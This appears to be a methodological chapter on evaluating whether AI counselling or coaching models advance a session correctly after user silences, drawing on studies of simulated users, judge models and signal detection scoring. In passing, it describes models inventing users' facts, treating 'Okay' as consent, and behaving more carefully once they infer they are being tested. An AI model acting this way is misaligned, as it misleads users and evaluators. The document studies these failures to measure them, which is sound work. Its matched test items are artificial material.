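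A more serious mistake is to supply the user's side of the conversation. The model might write a line for Dana and then answer it, or begin "Since you prefer the recordings..." when she has expressed no preference. In a similar case, Su and colleagues told models that an appointment had passed, and 54% of replies used wording associated with having attended it, although nothing in the conversation showed that the user had gone. (Their word-matching also caught hedged mentions, so the true share of unfounded assumptions is lower.) To catch this in Dana's session, someone should list every fact, choice and feeling that the reply attributes to her and look for each one in the earlier messages. Any that don't appear there are invented, and a reply that relies on one to advance the session shouldn't count as a good advance.

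"Okay" means yes after "Shall I draft the email to the college?", but after "Emailing the college is one possibility", it may mean only that Dana has read the sentence. Testers can check for this by putting the same "Okay" after both lines. A model that starts drafting in both cases is treating acknowledgement as consent. This check is most useful in the stage where Dana chooses what to do, because opening a comparison after an "Okay" does little harm.

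A note in square brackets could also make a model conclude that it is being tested, and it might then behave more carefully than usual. Searching the reply and any visible reasoning for words like "test" and "evaluation" will catch the obvious cases. But a model may not write this conclusion down, so the tester should also show the conversation to a fresh copy of the model and ask how likely the conversation is to come from a test. If the estimate is much higher with the bracketed note than with a plain "Okay" at the same point, the note is part of what makes the conversation look like a test.

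None of these checks makes one form completely safe, so the tester should run several forms and report each result. Suppose a model gets the finished list of options 50 times in each form. It starts the comparison 40 times after the bracketed note, 32 times after a tick and 25 times after the system message. All three forms mean that Dana has sent nothing, so the tester should report that the model advances between 50% and 80% of the time, depending on the wording. With 50 runs each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide. If another model were tested only with the bracketed note and scored 65%, that score would not show which model was better at leading.

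That range should exclude minimal replies. If the same model advances the dialogue 46 times out of 50 after "Okay", the higher figure may be reasonable, because "Okay" is evidence that Dana is present and ready to go on.

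## Building the session around the silent turns

A note such as "[no reply for 60 seconds]" can call for opposite replies at different points in Dana's session, so the tester has to choose where the silences go. Five places are worth testing:

1. After a finished stage. Dana has listed three options and written that she can't think of any more, so the model should start the comparison.
2. Inside an unfinished stage. Dana has named one option and called it "the obvious one", so the model should leave room for others.
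3. After a painful disclosure. Dana has just written that she failed this class once before and hasn't told anyone. The model should respond to that and leave the next stage alone for now.
4. After "let me think". Dana has asked for time, and the model should give it to her.
5. After the final stage. Dana has confirmed her plan, so the model should close the session.

The painful disclosure tests the case where a stage is finished but the user isn't ready to move on. Dana may have chosen her next step, which completes the fourth stage, and still not want to review it right after admitting something she is ashamed of. "Let me think" is the easiest case, and a model that advances there probably isn't using the conversation at all to decide when to advance. The silence after the final stage tests whether a model invents new topics to keep the session going.

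### Why finished stages are not enough

Chen and colleagues planned their empty turns only for the ends of stages, which favours a model that always moves on. Suppose model A advances after every empty turn, while model B advances after 90% of those in finished stages and 10% of those in unfinished ones. On finished stages alone, A scores 100% and B scores 90%. If the tester adds an equal number of unfinished stages, where the model should not advance, A drops to 50% and B stays at 90%.

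This bias does more damage if developers train on the scores. Chen and colleagues also used their tournament verdicts as a reward for training a counselling model, and the trained version beat the original by 62 to 25. If the verdicts on Progression come only from finished stages, that part of the reward does not train a model to wait.

The unfinished cases also have to look like the finished ones. If the model's last message is a statement in every finished case and a question in every unfinished one, a model can pass by checking for a question mark. A test shouldn't depend on that cue alone, though it is a fair one in real conversation. The best control is a matched pair of conversations with the same length and the same final message from the model, differing only in something Dana wrote, so that a model has to use what she wrote to get both right.

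### One silence or several

A single silent turn shows only the model's first reaction. A second one tests how the model handles the situation its first reply created. Dana has a question to answer if the model asked "Are you ready to compare these?", but if it wrote "Take your time", she has nothing to answer and may be waiting for the model. The tester therefore has to judge the second reply in light of the first, rather than against a response fixed in advance.

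Three silent turns in a row are probably enough to show whether a model is stuck. If the user has said "let me think", the model should wait at the first silent turn, but checking in is reasonable by the third. The tester should report the first silence separately because it is the only one that occurs under the same conditions for every model.

### Certifying that a stage is finished

A silence counts as a missed advance only if the stage was finished. The turn number doesn't reliably show this, because speakers can reach turn 10 without achieving anything. Human raters can judge whether a stage is finished by reading the conversation. This works well for conversations written in advance but is too slow for live ones, which need a rule that a program can apply to what the user has said.

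Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote such rules for Evoke-Sim, a simulated client for testing counsellors who help people stop smoking, in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*. Evoke-Sim covers evoking, the part of motivational interviewing in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change. They divided evoking into three stages with the help of experts.

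| Stage | The stage ends when | The client leaves when |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalence | The client has voiced a reason to quit and a reason to keep smoking | This hasn't happened within 10 client turns, or the counsellor has asked for next steps or commitment three times |
| Change talk | The change score reaches 3 | The score falls to its floor, or the counsellor has made three such requests |
| Commitment | The client commits to change after discussing a next step | The score falls to its floor |

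The change score is the number of the client's last ten turns that favour quitting minus the number that favour smoking, so six for, two against and two neutral give a score of 4. The floor lies between −3 and −6. A lower floor makes the client more patient, and it is lower for people who said they were more confident about quitting, more ready to quit, or more convinced that quitting was important.

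### A client who leaves when pressed too early

Evoke-Sim penalises a premature advance through the client's behaviour. If the counsellor asks about next steps during the first two stages, the client refuses. The program counts these refusals, and after three of them the client ends the session. A ten-turn limit on the first stage penalises counsellors who take too long. Since the counsellor loses only a turn for each of the first two premature requests, a tester who wants to measure false advances should record every premature request.

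A second set of rules controls what the client can reveal. At the start, the language model playing the client sees only background facts, such as how many cigarettes the person smokes a day. The program hides the reasons for quitting, the obstacles and the possible next steps. It releases at most one of these per turn, and only if the counsellor has asked for that kind of information. If the counsellor asks for three or more kinds at once, the program releases nothing. If the counsellor argues or confronts, the client objects and either refuses to answer or defends smoking.

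Zhu and colleagues built 83 client profiles from real conversations between smokers and an earlier counselling chatbot. They then tested three counsellors, using GPT-5.2 for every role, including the clients. MINA is deliberately bad, with instructions to pressure and judge the client. MIBot has a careful prompt about motivational interviewing, which includes a warning not to rush into planning. MI-Evoke has the same prompt, but the program also gives it the current stage and the change score. For comparison, each counsellor also talked with an ordinary simulated client that had the full profile from the start and no rules about revealing it.

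| Client | Counsellor | Drew out ambivalence | Reached commitment | Average turns |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | MINA | 92% | 89% | 26.5 |
| Ordinary | MIBot | 95% | 94% | 28.5 |
| Ordinary | MI-Evoke | 100% | 100% | 18.1 |
| Evoke-Sim | MINA | 49% | 0% | 18.6 |
| Evoke-Sim | MIBot | 100% | 23% | 33.5 |
| Evoke-Sim | MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% | 18.5 |

The ordinary client committed to change in 89% of sessions with MINA, a counsellor designed to bully it. A client that agreeable will make almost any counsellor look good at moving a session forward. MINA never succeeded with the Evoke-Sim client, but that result doesn't measure bad timing alone, because the client also reacts to confrontation.

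MIBot probably lingered too long. It drew out 90% of the clients' obstacles but only 32% of their reasons to quit, and its sessions were the longest. A standard rating of counselling quality barely reflected this. MIBot averaged 3.81 out of 5 with Evoke-Sim, against 4.37 for MI-Evoke, and scored higher than MI-Evoke on empathy. A counsellor can evidently sound good without moving the session forward, which is a reason to count advances as well as rate replies.

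The results don't show how real smokers would respond. The rule that a client leaves after three early requests comes from theory, and nobody has checked it against real clients who left. Evoke-Sim also doesn't test silence, because its client answers every turn. But a tester can borrow its rules for certifying stages and holding back information, and add silent turns where needed.

### Whether to tell the model the stages

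The gap between MIBot and MI-Evoke suggests that telling a model the stage can matter a great deal. But the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because MI-Evoke also received goals and instructions for each stage and chose its strategy in a separate step. It also used the same signals that determined when the client would move on, which made the test somewhat unfair in its favor.

A silence test should run both ways, once with Dana's five stages listed in the prompt and once with only a request for help with a problem. A model that advances in the listed version and stalls in the other needs a better prompt more than it needs better judgement. In neither version should the prompt announce that a stage has just finished, because that comes close to telling the model to move on. (Products can use an automatic stage controller that does exactly this, but then the controller is doing the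 leading.)

### Fixed histories and live sessions

A fixed history is a conversation that the tester writes in advance, ending in a silence. Every model gets the same words, so differences in the replies come from the models and from chance. Fixed histories take little work to write, and raters can check each one before the test. But the tested model didn't write the earlier replies. For example, if Dana lists three options in the history, a model gets credit for what it does next even if it would never have got Dana to list them.

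In a live session, the model talks to a simulated user from the beginning, so it has to reach each stage itself. But every model then has a different conversation, and the simulated user becomes a large source of error.

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured this error on 375 customer-service tasks. They kept the same service agent, GPT-5.5, and changed only the model playing the customer. Across seven simulated customers, the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, a 15.2-point gap. Some of that gap may be chance, since each customer model did each task once, but a gap that size between two tested models would normally look like a real difference in ability.

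### Simulated users who say too much

Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulated customers followed their instructions, one of which was to wait for the agent to ask before giving specific information. In one phone-support task, the customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number before the agent had asked for either. Disclosing information too early was the most common failure, with 480 cases. The customer abandoned or changed the goal in 134 cases.

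Premature disclosure hardly showed in the success rates. It lowered the agent's success by only 4 points on average, while abandoning or changing the goal lowered it by about 52. The customer broke its instructions in 24.4% of the episodes where the agent succeeded. In successful episodes where the customer disclosed too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked slightly fewer questions.

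In a silence test, the tester wants to see whether the model does that missing work. If simulated Dana lists her options and adds "I suppose recordings would cost me the least", she has started the comparison herself. The model then only has to agree with her for the transcript to look like a smooth move to the next stage.

Choosing a better simulated user helps somewhat. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed all its instructions in 86.4% of episodes, compared with 59.9% for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures depend on the judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote the criteria and missed some failures. Of 54 phone-support episodes in which the customer skipped a required action, 23 still passed every criterion.

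Hiding information from the simulated user, as Evoke-Sim does, is a stronger fix because a model can't leak information it doesn't have, but it can still invent facts. Zhu and colleagues found invented facts in 47% of Evoke-Sim's client turns, compared with 55% for the ordinary simulated client and 7% for real smokers. For the silent turn itself, the safest fix is for the test program to insert the silence without calling the simulated user.

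### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users can follow every instruction and still not act like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people role-playing customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks with 31 simulated users on the same tasks. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. The simulated users tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained when the agent made mistakes. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

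The shortage of short messages from simulated users matters most here, because a stalled user often writes very little. A model tested only with simulated users could receive few bare "ok"s in a whole evaluation. Prompting the simulator to behave more realistically may not fix this. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. That trial covered only 50 tasks, so other prompts might do better.

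Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users can make tasks look too hard as well as too easy. They chose shopping tasks by how often an agent had completed them in five runs with a simulated user. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed in the simulated runs. Some of that rise is expected, because tasks chosen for scoring zero will tend to score higher on any second attempt. That doesn't explain the drop on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, where the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

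The simulated users' results were off by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A tester who adjusts simulated Dana until she sounds natural to the research team may only be making her talk like the team.

Ordinary chat models stay on task but sound unnatural as simulated users, while models trained on real users' messages sound natural but often drift off task or stop early. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do both. It produced a usable conversation 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. But its training rewards it for conveying everything the user wants and then ending the conversation. It would need different training to play Dana, because stalling with something left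 unsaid is nearly the opposite behavior.

### Clients who stop following

Most simulated clients are poor at stalling because they soon start agreeing with the counsellor. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, call this "counselor-following" and built a client, CARS, that has reasons to resist. Each client has a diagram of beliefs based on cognitive behavioural therapy. After every counsellor message, the model playing the client works through these steps:

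1. It identifies the topic and checks whether that topic touches a sensitive belief.
2. If it does, the model checks whether the counsellor's approach confirms what the client feared.
3. If the fear is confirmed, the client becomes defensive or avoids the subject. If the counsellor has eased it, the client cooperates.
4. The model updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the reply. At a very low score, the client ends the conversation.

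Suppose Dana believes that people who need special arrangements are lazy. If the model says "You could simply ask the college for help", she may answer "Okay" and add nothing more, whereas an ordinary simulated user would have said the email was a great idea. Moving to the comparison stage won't address the belief that made Dana stall. The model would do better to ask what makes the email hard to send.

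Qin and colleagues ran 19 counselling models with both resistant (CARS) and cooperative clients. The four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, all scored higher for cognitive therapy skill with the resistant clients, which is odd if resistance makes the job harder. Qin and colleagues conclude that these models avoided the difficult subjects and that the judge model gave them higher scores for it. That is plausible, since the models shifted towards safe explanations and questions. But the human experts rated only two other counselling models and the team's own four, so there is no human rating of GPT-5.4 on its own to compare with the judge's score.

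CARS clients also don't always resist. The share of openly resistant client turns rose with most counsellors, for example from 12% to 43% with DeepSeek-V3.2, but fell from 11% to 8% with Gemini 3.1. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their clients may not cover passive withdrawal, the kind of resistance closest to silence. A tester could add it by having the program replace the client's words with a minimal reply or a silent turn when the emotion score drops below a set level.

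Their training method favours moving on, as does a test with only finished stages. The counselling model earns 0.5 points for moving to the next step of the session, or 2.5 if the client's emotion score is above 70. It loses at most 1 point for upsetting the client and 0.1 per step for straying from the current stage. If an early move counts as moving forward, the model can rush a contented client and still gain points overall.

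### A complete plan for Dana's session

The first of the plan's two parts uses fixed histories. Each row of the table gives a matched pair of messages. Dana writes one of them, the model's reply is the same in both versions, and then Dana goes silent.

| Stage | Dana's message when the model should advance | Dana's message when it should wait | Model's last message in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the problem | "I work Tuesdays and keep missing class. That's the whole problem." | "I work Tuesdays and keep missing class. That's the first part of it." | "So your shift clashes with the class." |
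| List the options | "Swap shifts, get recordings or go on Saturdays. I can't think of any more." | "Swap shifts, get recordings or go on Saturdays. There's one more, let me think." | "That gives us three so far." |
| Compare them | "Swapping costs me pay, Saturdays cost me my day off, and recordings are free." | "Swapping costs me pay and recordings are free. I'm just looking up the Saturday times." | "So recordings are the cheapest so far." |
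| Choose a step | "I've decided. I'll email the college on Monday." | "I could email them. But I failed this class once, and I've never told anyone." | "Thank you for telling me." |
| Review | "Email on Monday, chase it on Thursday. That's everything, thanks." | "Email on Monday, chase it on Thursday. Hang on, I'm writing that down." | "That's a clear plan." |

In the last row, advancing means closing the session. In the fourth row, a check-in is as good as waiting if it responds to what Dana has just admitted. A model that always advances gets five of the ten right, and so does one that always waits.

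Before using a pair, the tester should have several raters estimate the chance that Dana is ready in each version. Given the penalties used earlier for her session, their estimates should be above 95% for the advance version and below 30% for the wait version. If the raters don't agree on this, the tester should rewrite the pair. Five pairs about one person are too few. Ten problems with five pairs each give 100 histories. Running each history with and without the list of stages, and with three forms of silence, takes 600 replies per model.

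The second part is a live session with a simulated Dana, which shows whether the model can reach the stages on its own. The program certifies each stage by a rule:

- The problem is named when Dana has confirmed a summary of it.
- The list is finished when it has at least two options and Dana has said that she has no more.
- The comparison is finished when she has given a cost or benefit for every option.
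- The choice is made when she has named a step and a day.
- The review is finished when she has confirmed the plan.

Simulated Dana sees only her background and the facts for the current stage, and the program releases a new fact when the model asks for it. The program normally inserts two silences in each stage, one partway through and one once the rule is met, but it should skip the first in some stages so that the second doesn't become a signal to move on.

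If the model advances too early, Dana says she hasn't finished, and the third time this happens she ends the session. If the model fails to advance after a finished stage, the program sends up to two more silent turns. It then has Dana ask for the next stage, so that the tester can still see the rest of the session. Someone should read the transcripts for places where Dana began a stage without being asked, and leave those transitions out of the model's score.

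Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for the broad comparison, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For this test, people could play Dana in a few dozen live sessions and stop typing whenever they naturally would. If the models rank differently with people than with simulated users, the tester should trust the results from people.

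## Scoring the replies

Dana's session yields hundreds of replies from each model. It helps to decide what each reply did before judging whether it was right. For example, "Let's compare the three" opens the comparison stage whether or not Dana has finished her list. To score it as a good advance or a false advance, the tester then has to look up which kind of silence came before it.

### Eight kinds of reply

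All the examples below answer a silence after Dana has named three options.

| Code | Example | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | "Take all the time you need." | Gives the user time and asks for nothing |
| Check in | "Are you ready to go on, or would you like longer?" | Asks about the user's readiness or needs |
| Offer a choice | "We could compare these now or look for a fourth. Which would you prefer?" | Names two or more next steps and lets the user pick |
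| Advance | "Let's compare them. What would each one cost you?" | Starts the work of the next stage |
| Repeat | "What other options can you think of?" | Asks again for what the current stage has already asked for |
| Add filler | "Three options is a great start! Changing a routine is never easy." | Adds words but no time, question or step |
| Invent the user's answer | "Since you can't afford to lose the pay, swapping is out." | Relies on a fact, choice or feeling the user never expressed |
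| Close the session | "Good luck with the class. Come back any time." | Ends the conversation |

Replies that treat the blank turn as a technical fault get a ninth code.

Most disputes will be about what counts as an "advance." If the model writes "Next, we'll compare them" and stops, the reply should be scored as filler, because it announces the comparison without starting it and gives Dana nothing to answer. It is safer to count a reply as an advance only if Dana could answer it by doing part of the comparison, or if the model does part of it using facts she has supplied.

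If the model closes the session before the final review, it leaves Dana with her problem unsolved. This is worse than an ordinary false advance, so the tester should count early closings separately.

### Replies that do more than one thing

Many replies will fit two codes. For example, "Great list! Which would cost you the most in lost pay?" is filler followed by an advance. Ranking the codes and keeping only the highest loses information, as a study of an automated interviewer illustrates.

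In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI voice model an interview outline and had it interview 15 students about their use of AI tools. Two researchers then coded all 428 of the model's turns.

| Code | Meaning | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Open question | Advances the outline | 128 | 29.9% |
| Acknowledgement | Only shows that the bot has heard | 116 | 27.1% |
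| Stacked questions | Two or more questions in one turn | 66 | 15.4% |
| Other | Fits no other code | 52 | 12.1% |
| Restatement | Paraphrases the last answer | 30 | 7.0% |
| Probe | Asks for an example or more detail | 21 | 4.9% |
| Transition | Scripted change of topic | 15 | 3.5% |

Each turn got one code, and "stacked questions" took priority over the rest. That code describes the form of a turn, whereas "probe" and "transition" describe its purpose, so a turn that changed the topic and asked two questions was coded only as stacked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their counts of open questions and probes are minimums for this reason. Readers also can't tell from the table how often the bot moved the interview on.

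The main findings hold despite the problem. The bot rarely asked anyone to go deeper, and it asked more than one question in 28.7% of the turns that contained a question, despite an instruction to ask one at a time. People often answered only the first. Dana could do the same if a model asked "Any more options? And which would cost you the most?" in one message.

The study also supports giving filler its own code. One participant complained that the bot "just kept saying, wow, that's interesting", while participants who felt heard cited its paraphrases.

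For a silence test, coders can avoid the priority problem by marking every code that applies and then deriving one outcome for the score:

| Reply | Codes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "No rush. Can you think of any others?" | Wait, repeat | No advance |
| "Are you ready to compare them? If so, which would cost you the most?" | Check in, advance | Advance |
| "There's room for a fourth. Which of these three would cost you the most?" | Advance | Advance, with room to go back |
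| "You need the pay, so let's compare the other two." | Invent, advance | Unfounded advance |

A reply counts as an advance if any part of it starts the next stage, because Dana will see that part too. A separate mark for "room to go back" is useful because a premature advance does less harm when it is gentle. An unfounded advance earns no credit if the stage was finished and counts as a false advance if it wasn't.

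Two people should code the replies independently, without knowing which model wrote them or which response the tester expected. They should calculate their agreement on each code before discussing their differences. Zhang and colleagues settled every disagreement by discussion but chose not to calculate agreement, so other teams can't tell which codes are hard to apply.

### Looking forwards and looking back

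A program can also measure a reply's direction without codes. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, measured the direction of counsellors' replies at Crisis Text Line, an American text-message service for people in crisis. These counsellors have to move a conversation towards a solution while responding to what the texter has said.

The method starts from the range of messages that tend to surround a phrase. After a counsellor asks whether the texter has "confided to anyone", the replies are mostly about friends, sisters and other possible confidants, but the question can follow almost anything. "Sounds frustrating" has the opposite pattern. It follows descriptions of frustrating situations, and the replies to it vary widely. So the first phrase looks forwards and the second looks back. For each phrase *w*, the program works in four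 steps:

1. It collects the texter messages that came just after a counsellor used *w*, and those that came just before.
2. It turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that puts messages on similar subjects close together.
3. It finds the centre of the replies and their average distance from it, which is the forwards-range. It does the same with the earlier messages to get the backwards-range.
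4. It subtracts one from the other to get the orientation:

$$\Omega_w = \overleftarrow{\sigma_w} - \overrightarrow{\sigma_w}$$

The left-pointing arrow marks the backwards-range and the right-pointing arrow marks the forwards-range. A positive score means the replies to a phrase are more predictable than what came before it, so the phrase is oriented forwards. A sentence's score is a weighted average of its phrases' scores.

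For a message with several sentences, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil keep both the lowest and the highest sentence score. This works well for messages that contain both forward-looking and backward-looking sentences, because averaging the scores would make those messages appear to be neither. Such messages made up 52% of the counsellor messages with more than one sentence.

To check the measure, one of the two researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand with the strategies that counsellors learn in training. Sentences that reflected the texter's feelings or praised their efforts scored as backward-looking, and those that prompted problem solving scored as forward-looking. Counting questions worked less well. About 61% of sentences with a question mark were forward-looking, but so were 21% of those without one.

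Texters rated conversations as more helpful when the counsellor looked back more. The longest conversations, however, had weaker forward-looking messages, which could be a sign of stalling. Both patterns held when the researchers compared counsellors instead of individual conversations, so difficult texters are less likely to explain them. Counsellors who tended to look back were more likely to get helpful ratings (a difference of 0.30 standard deviations), and those who pushed forward least had longer conversations (0.54). These are still correlations, and only 26% of texters answered the survey.

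This need not conflict with the finding by Althoff and colleagues that successful counsellors got through the early stages faster, because a counsellor can reach problem solving early and keep referring to what the texter said. A reply to Dana that does both might be "You said Tuesday's pay matters. How would each option affect it?"

The measure works for silence tests even when the user's last turn is blank, because it scores a reply by how people have used its phrases in the past. But a forward-looking reply doesn't always advance the dialogue. "Can you think of any others?" would probably score as forward-looking because it invites a narrow range of answers, yet it keeps Dana in the listing stage. Orientation is therefore better as a second measure, to show whether a model that advances the dialogue also acknowledges what the user has said.

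### Codes, ratings and comparisons

A judge can rate how good a reply is, or pick the better of two models' replies, instead of coding what each reply did.

One advantage of coding is that people and judge models tend to agree more on facts than on quality. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools in conversation, the judge and human annotators reached a kappa of 0.68 on whether the agent completed the task and 0.53 on five aspects of dialogue quality. The two figures use different versions of kappa, so the gap is only approximate. More importantly, ranking the agents by quality gave a very different order from ranking them by completion, with a correlation of 0.23. A high rating for dialogue quality would be similarly weak evidence that a model can lead Dana through her session.

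*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) reports similar results for simulated medical exams. The judge and human examiners agreed moderately on a checklist overall (0.41, where 1 is perfect) and strongly at stations that involved only a patient (0.85). The human raters barely agreed with each other on naturalness, fluency and coherence, so there was no stable human opinion for the judge to match. Those ratings covered only 12 dialogues.

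*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling in Japanese, reports poor agreement between individual experts, at 0.20 to 0.26 on four scales and 0.03 on a fifth. The experts criticised the AI counsellors for being directive and emotionally shallow, while the judge models often scored "rapid planning" highly. A judge model that does this would give high marks to a model that rushed Dana into the comparison.

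A rating scale can still be useful for qualities that codes miss, such as tact. A short scale is probably best, since *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judge models' scores agreed most with people's on a scale of 0 to 5 and least on a scale of 0 to 10.

Comparing two replies gives the judge a concrete reference point, which is why Chen and colleagues preferred it for *PsychePass*. But a forced choice can produce a winner even when the replies hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. When the same judges scored the answers separately, the average gap between paired answers was less than 0.4 points out of 10. It took an average of 11 runs to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability.

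Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so the flip rate should be lower when one reply is clearly better. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so position bias may explain some of the flips. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a more worrying result. Adding features that appeal to a judge without improving the answer reversed about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of separate scores. In a silence test, a warm tone could easily have this effect.

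Comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry ratings built from them, only rank replies, so it makes sense to code every reply first and then compare only replies with the same code. For example, a comparison can show which of two replies people prefer when both advance the dialogue well.

### Asking a judge whether the conversation is stuck

Coding each reply separately can miss that a session as a whole makes no progress. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, had judge models rate whole conversations, using questions based on the forms and guidelines that human experts use. The conversations were 195 role-plays by students: 57 medical consultations about a tick bite, 53 about vaccinating a baby and 85 parent-teacher meetings.

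One criterion was whether the phases that suited the situation were recognisable: opening, information, argument or search for a solution, decision and closing. The score was 5 if all were clear and properly filled, and 1 if the conversation was stuck in one phase or phases were missing. The phases could come in any order and could recur.

This phase-completeness score was the most consistent single predictor of the expert's overall rating. Its correlation was 0.33 for the tick-bite consultations, 0.44 for vaccination and 0.40 for the parent-teacher meetings, a mean of 0.39. These correlations are modest, but the experts didn't agree closely with each other either. In the tick-bite consultations, the simulated patients' own ratings also correlated 0.33 with the expert's. A question about how openly the student steered the conversation, with agendas and transitions, gave correlations from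 −0.09 to 0.19, so getting through the phases seems to matter more to experts than announcing them.

The result doesn't validate the score as a measure of being stuck, because Hallmen and André compared it with the expert's general impression rather than with an expert's view of the phases. The result also comes from human students whose partners kept talking. In a silence test, a model that went through all five of Dana's stages on its own might score well, although the requirement that each phase be properly filled should lower its score.

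Their work on the judges is just as useful to a tester. With the same judge model, questions drawn from the experts' forms predicted the overall rating better than generic questions about empathy or clarity (0.42 against 0.32). Including the forms' descriptions of each score in the prompt added only 0.004. The choice of questions therefore matters much more than how closely the prompt quotes a manual.

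Small trials of judge prompts can also mislead. In a trial of 30 sessions, telling the judge to use the full scale raised the correlation for the coherence question from 0.35 to 0.53. Across all 195 sessions, it rose only from 0.35 to 0.39. A tester who tries several prompts on a few of Dana's sessions should expect the prompt that scores best to do worse on the rest.

### Two models and two kinds of mistake

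Suppose a tester runs models A and B through the same 50 sessions. Each session has two silences after finished stages, when the model should advance, and two during unfinished stages, when it shouldn't. That gives 100 silences of each kind per model.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Advances when due | 90 | 70 |
| Missed advances | 10 | 30 |
| False advances | 60 | 10 |
| Right decisions out of 200 | 130 | 160 |
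| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.03 | 1.81 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.77 | 0.38 |

A wins by 90 to 70 if only advances count, but it also moved on in 60 of the 100 cases where Dana needed more time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of whether people catch errors in AI-assisted work, where counting only caught errors rewards people for distrusting everything.

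The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two situations apart from how readily they act. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to language models deciding whether to act. If *H* is the share of due advances that a model makes and *F* is its rate of false advances, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

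The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For B, *d′* is 0.524 − (−1.282), or 1.81. For A, it is 1.282 − 0.253, or 1.03. A model that ignored the conversation and advanced at random would have a *d′* of 0, however often it advanced. The criterion *c* measures a model's bias toward or against advancing. A's negative value indicates a bias toward advancing, and B's positive value indicates a bias against it.

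A single accuracy figure can hide this difference. Dong and colleagues describe how two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, did on a test of when to use a software tool. Their accuracy, averaged over the cases that needed the tool and the cases that didn't, was almost identical, at 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely used the tool even when it should have and needs to act more, while the other used it most of the time and needs to act less.

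The distinction matters because a developer may be able to correct a model's caution without improving its judgement. Dong and colleagues retrained four models and shifted the criterion with no significant change in *d′*. If a developer made B advance often enough to catch 90 of the 100 due advances and its *d′* stayed at 1.81, B would make about 30 false advances, half as many as A.

As they stand, A makes 20 fewer missed advances than B and 50 more false ones. A is therefore better only if a missed advance is more than 2.5 times (50/20) as bad as a false one. With the penalties chosen earlier for an ordinary session (3 for a false advance and 1 for a missed one), A's total penalty is 190 and B's is 60.

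That calculation assumes both kinds of silence are equally common. If real users went quiet after finished stages three times as often as during unfinished ones, A would be preferable whenever a missed advance was more than 0.83 times as bad as a false one. The tester should therefore report the two rates separately, so that a company can weight them by how often each kind of silence occurs among its own users.

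*d′* becomes infinite when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of advances and 1 to the number of silences. The criterion, *c*, depends on how hard the cases are, so a *c* of 0.38 in one test doesn't mean the same as it does in another.

Both measures also treat all replies that aren't advances the same way. B's 30 missed advances could all be check-ins, which would give Dana an easy way to go on, or repeats of the old question, which wouldn't. Reports of *d′* should always include the full count of codes for each kind of silence.

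### How much the sessions narrow the answer

If the 100 silences were independent, a rate of 70% would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. The actual margin is wider because the silences come in pairs from the same session, and a model that fails to advance the dialogue after one silence with Dana is more likely to fail after the other.

The standard correction multiplies the variance by the design effect, where *m* is the number of silences of that kind per session and *r* is the correlation between them:

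$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)r$$

With two silences per session and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect is 1.5. The 100 silences then provide about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 11 points, so B's true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 59% to 81%.

Adding sessions reduces the margin more than adding silences does. If the tester doubled the due silences to four per session and the correlation stayed the same, the margin would fall only to 10 points. Running 100 sessions with two due silences each would bring it below 8.

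The correlation is rarely known in advance, but the tester can use the bootstrap instead of guessing it. A program draws 50 sessions at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rates. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends resampling whatever unit the test was built from and keeping compared models paired. Here that means drawing whole sessions and keeping A's and B's results for each session together.

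### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

Two people could reasonably code the 400 replies in this example by hand. For larger tests, a judge model will probably do most of the coding, and its mistakes will distort the rates.

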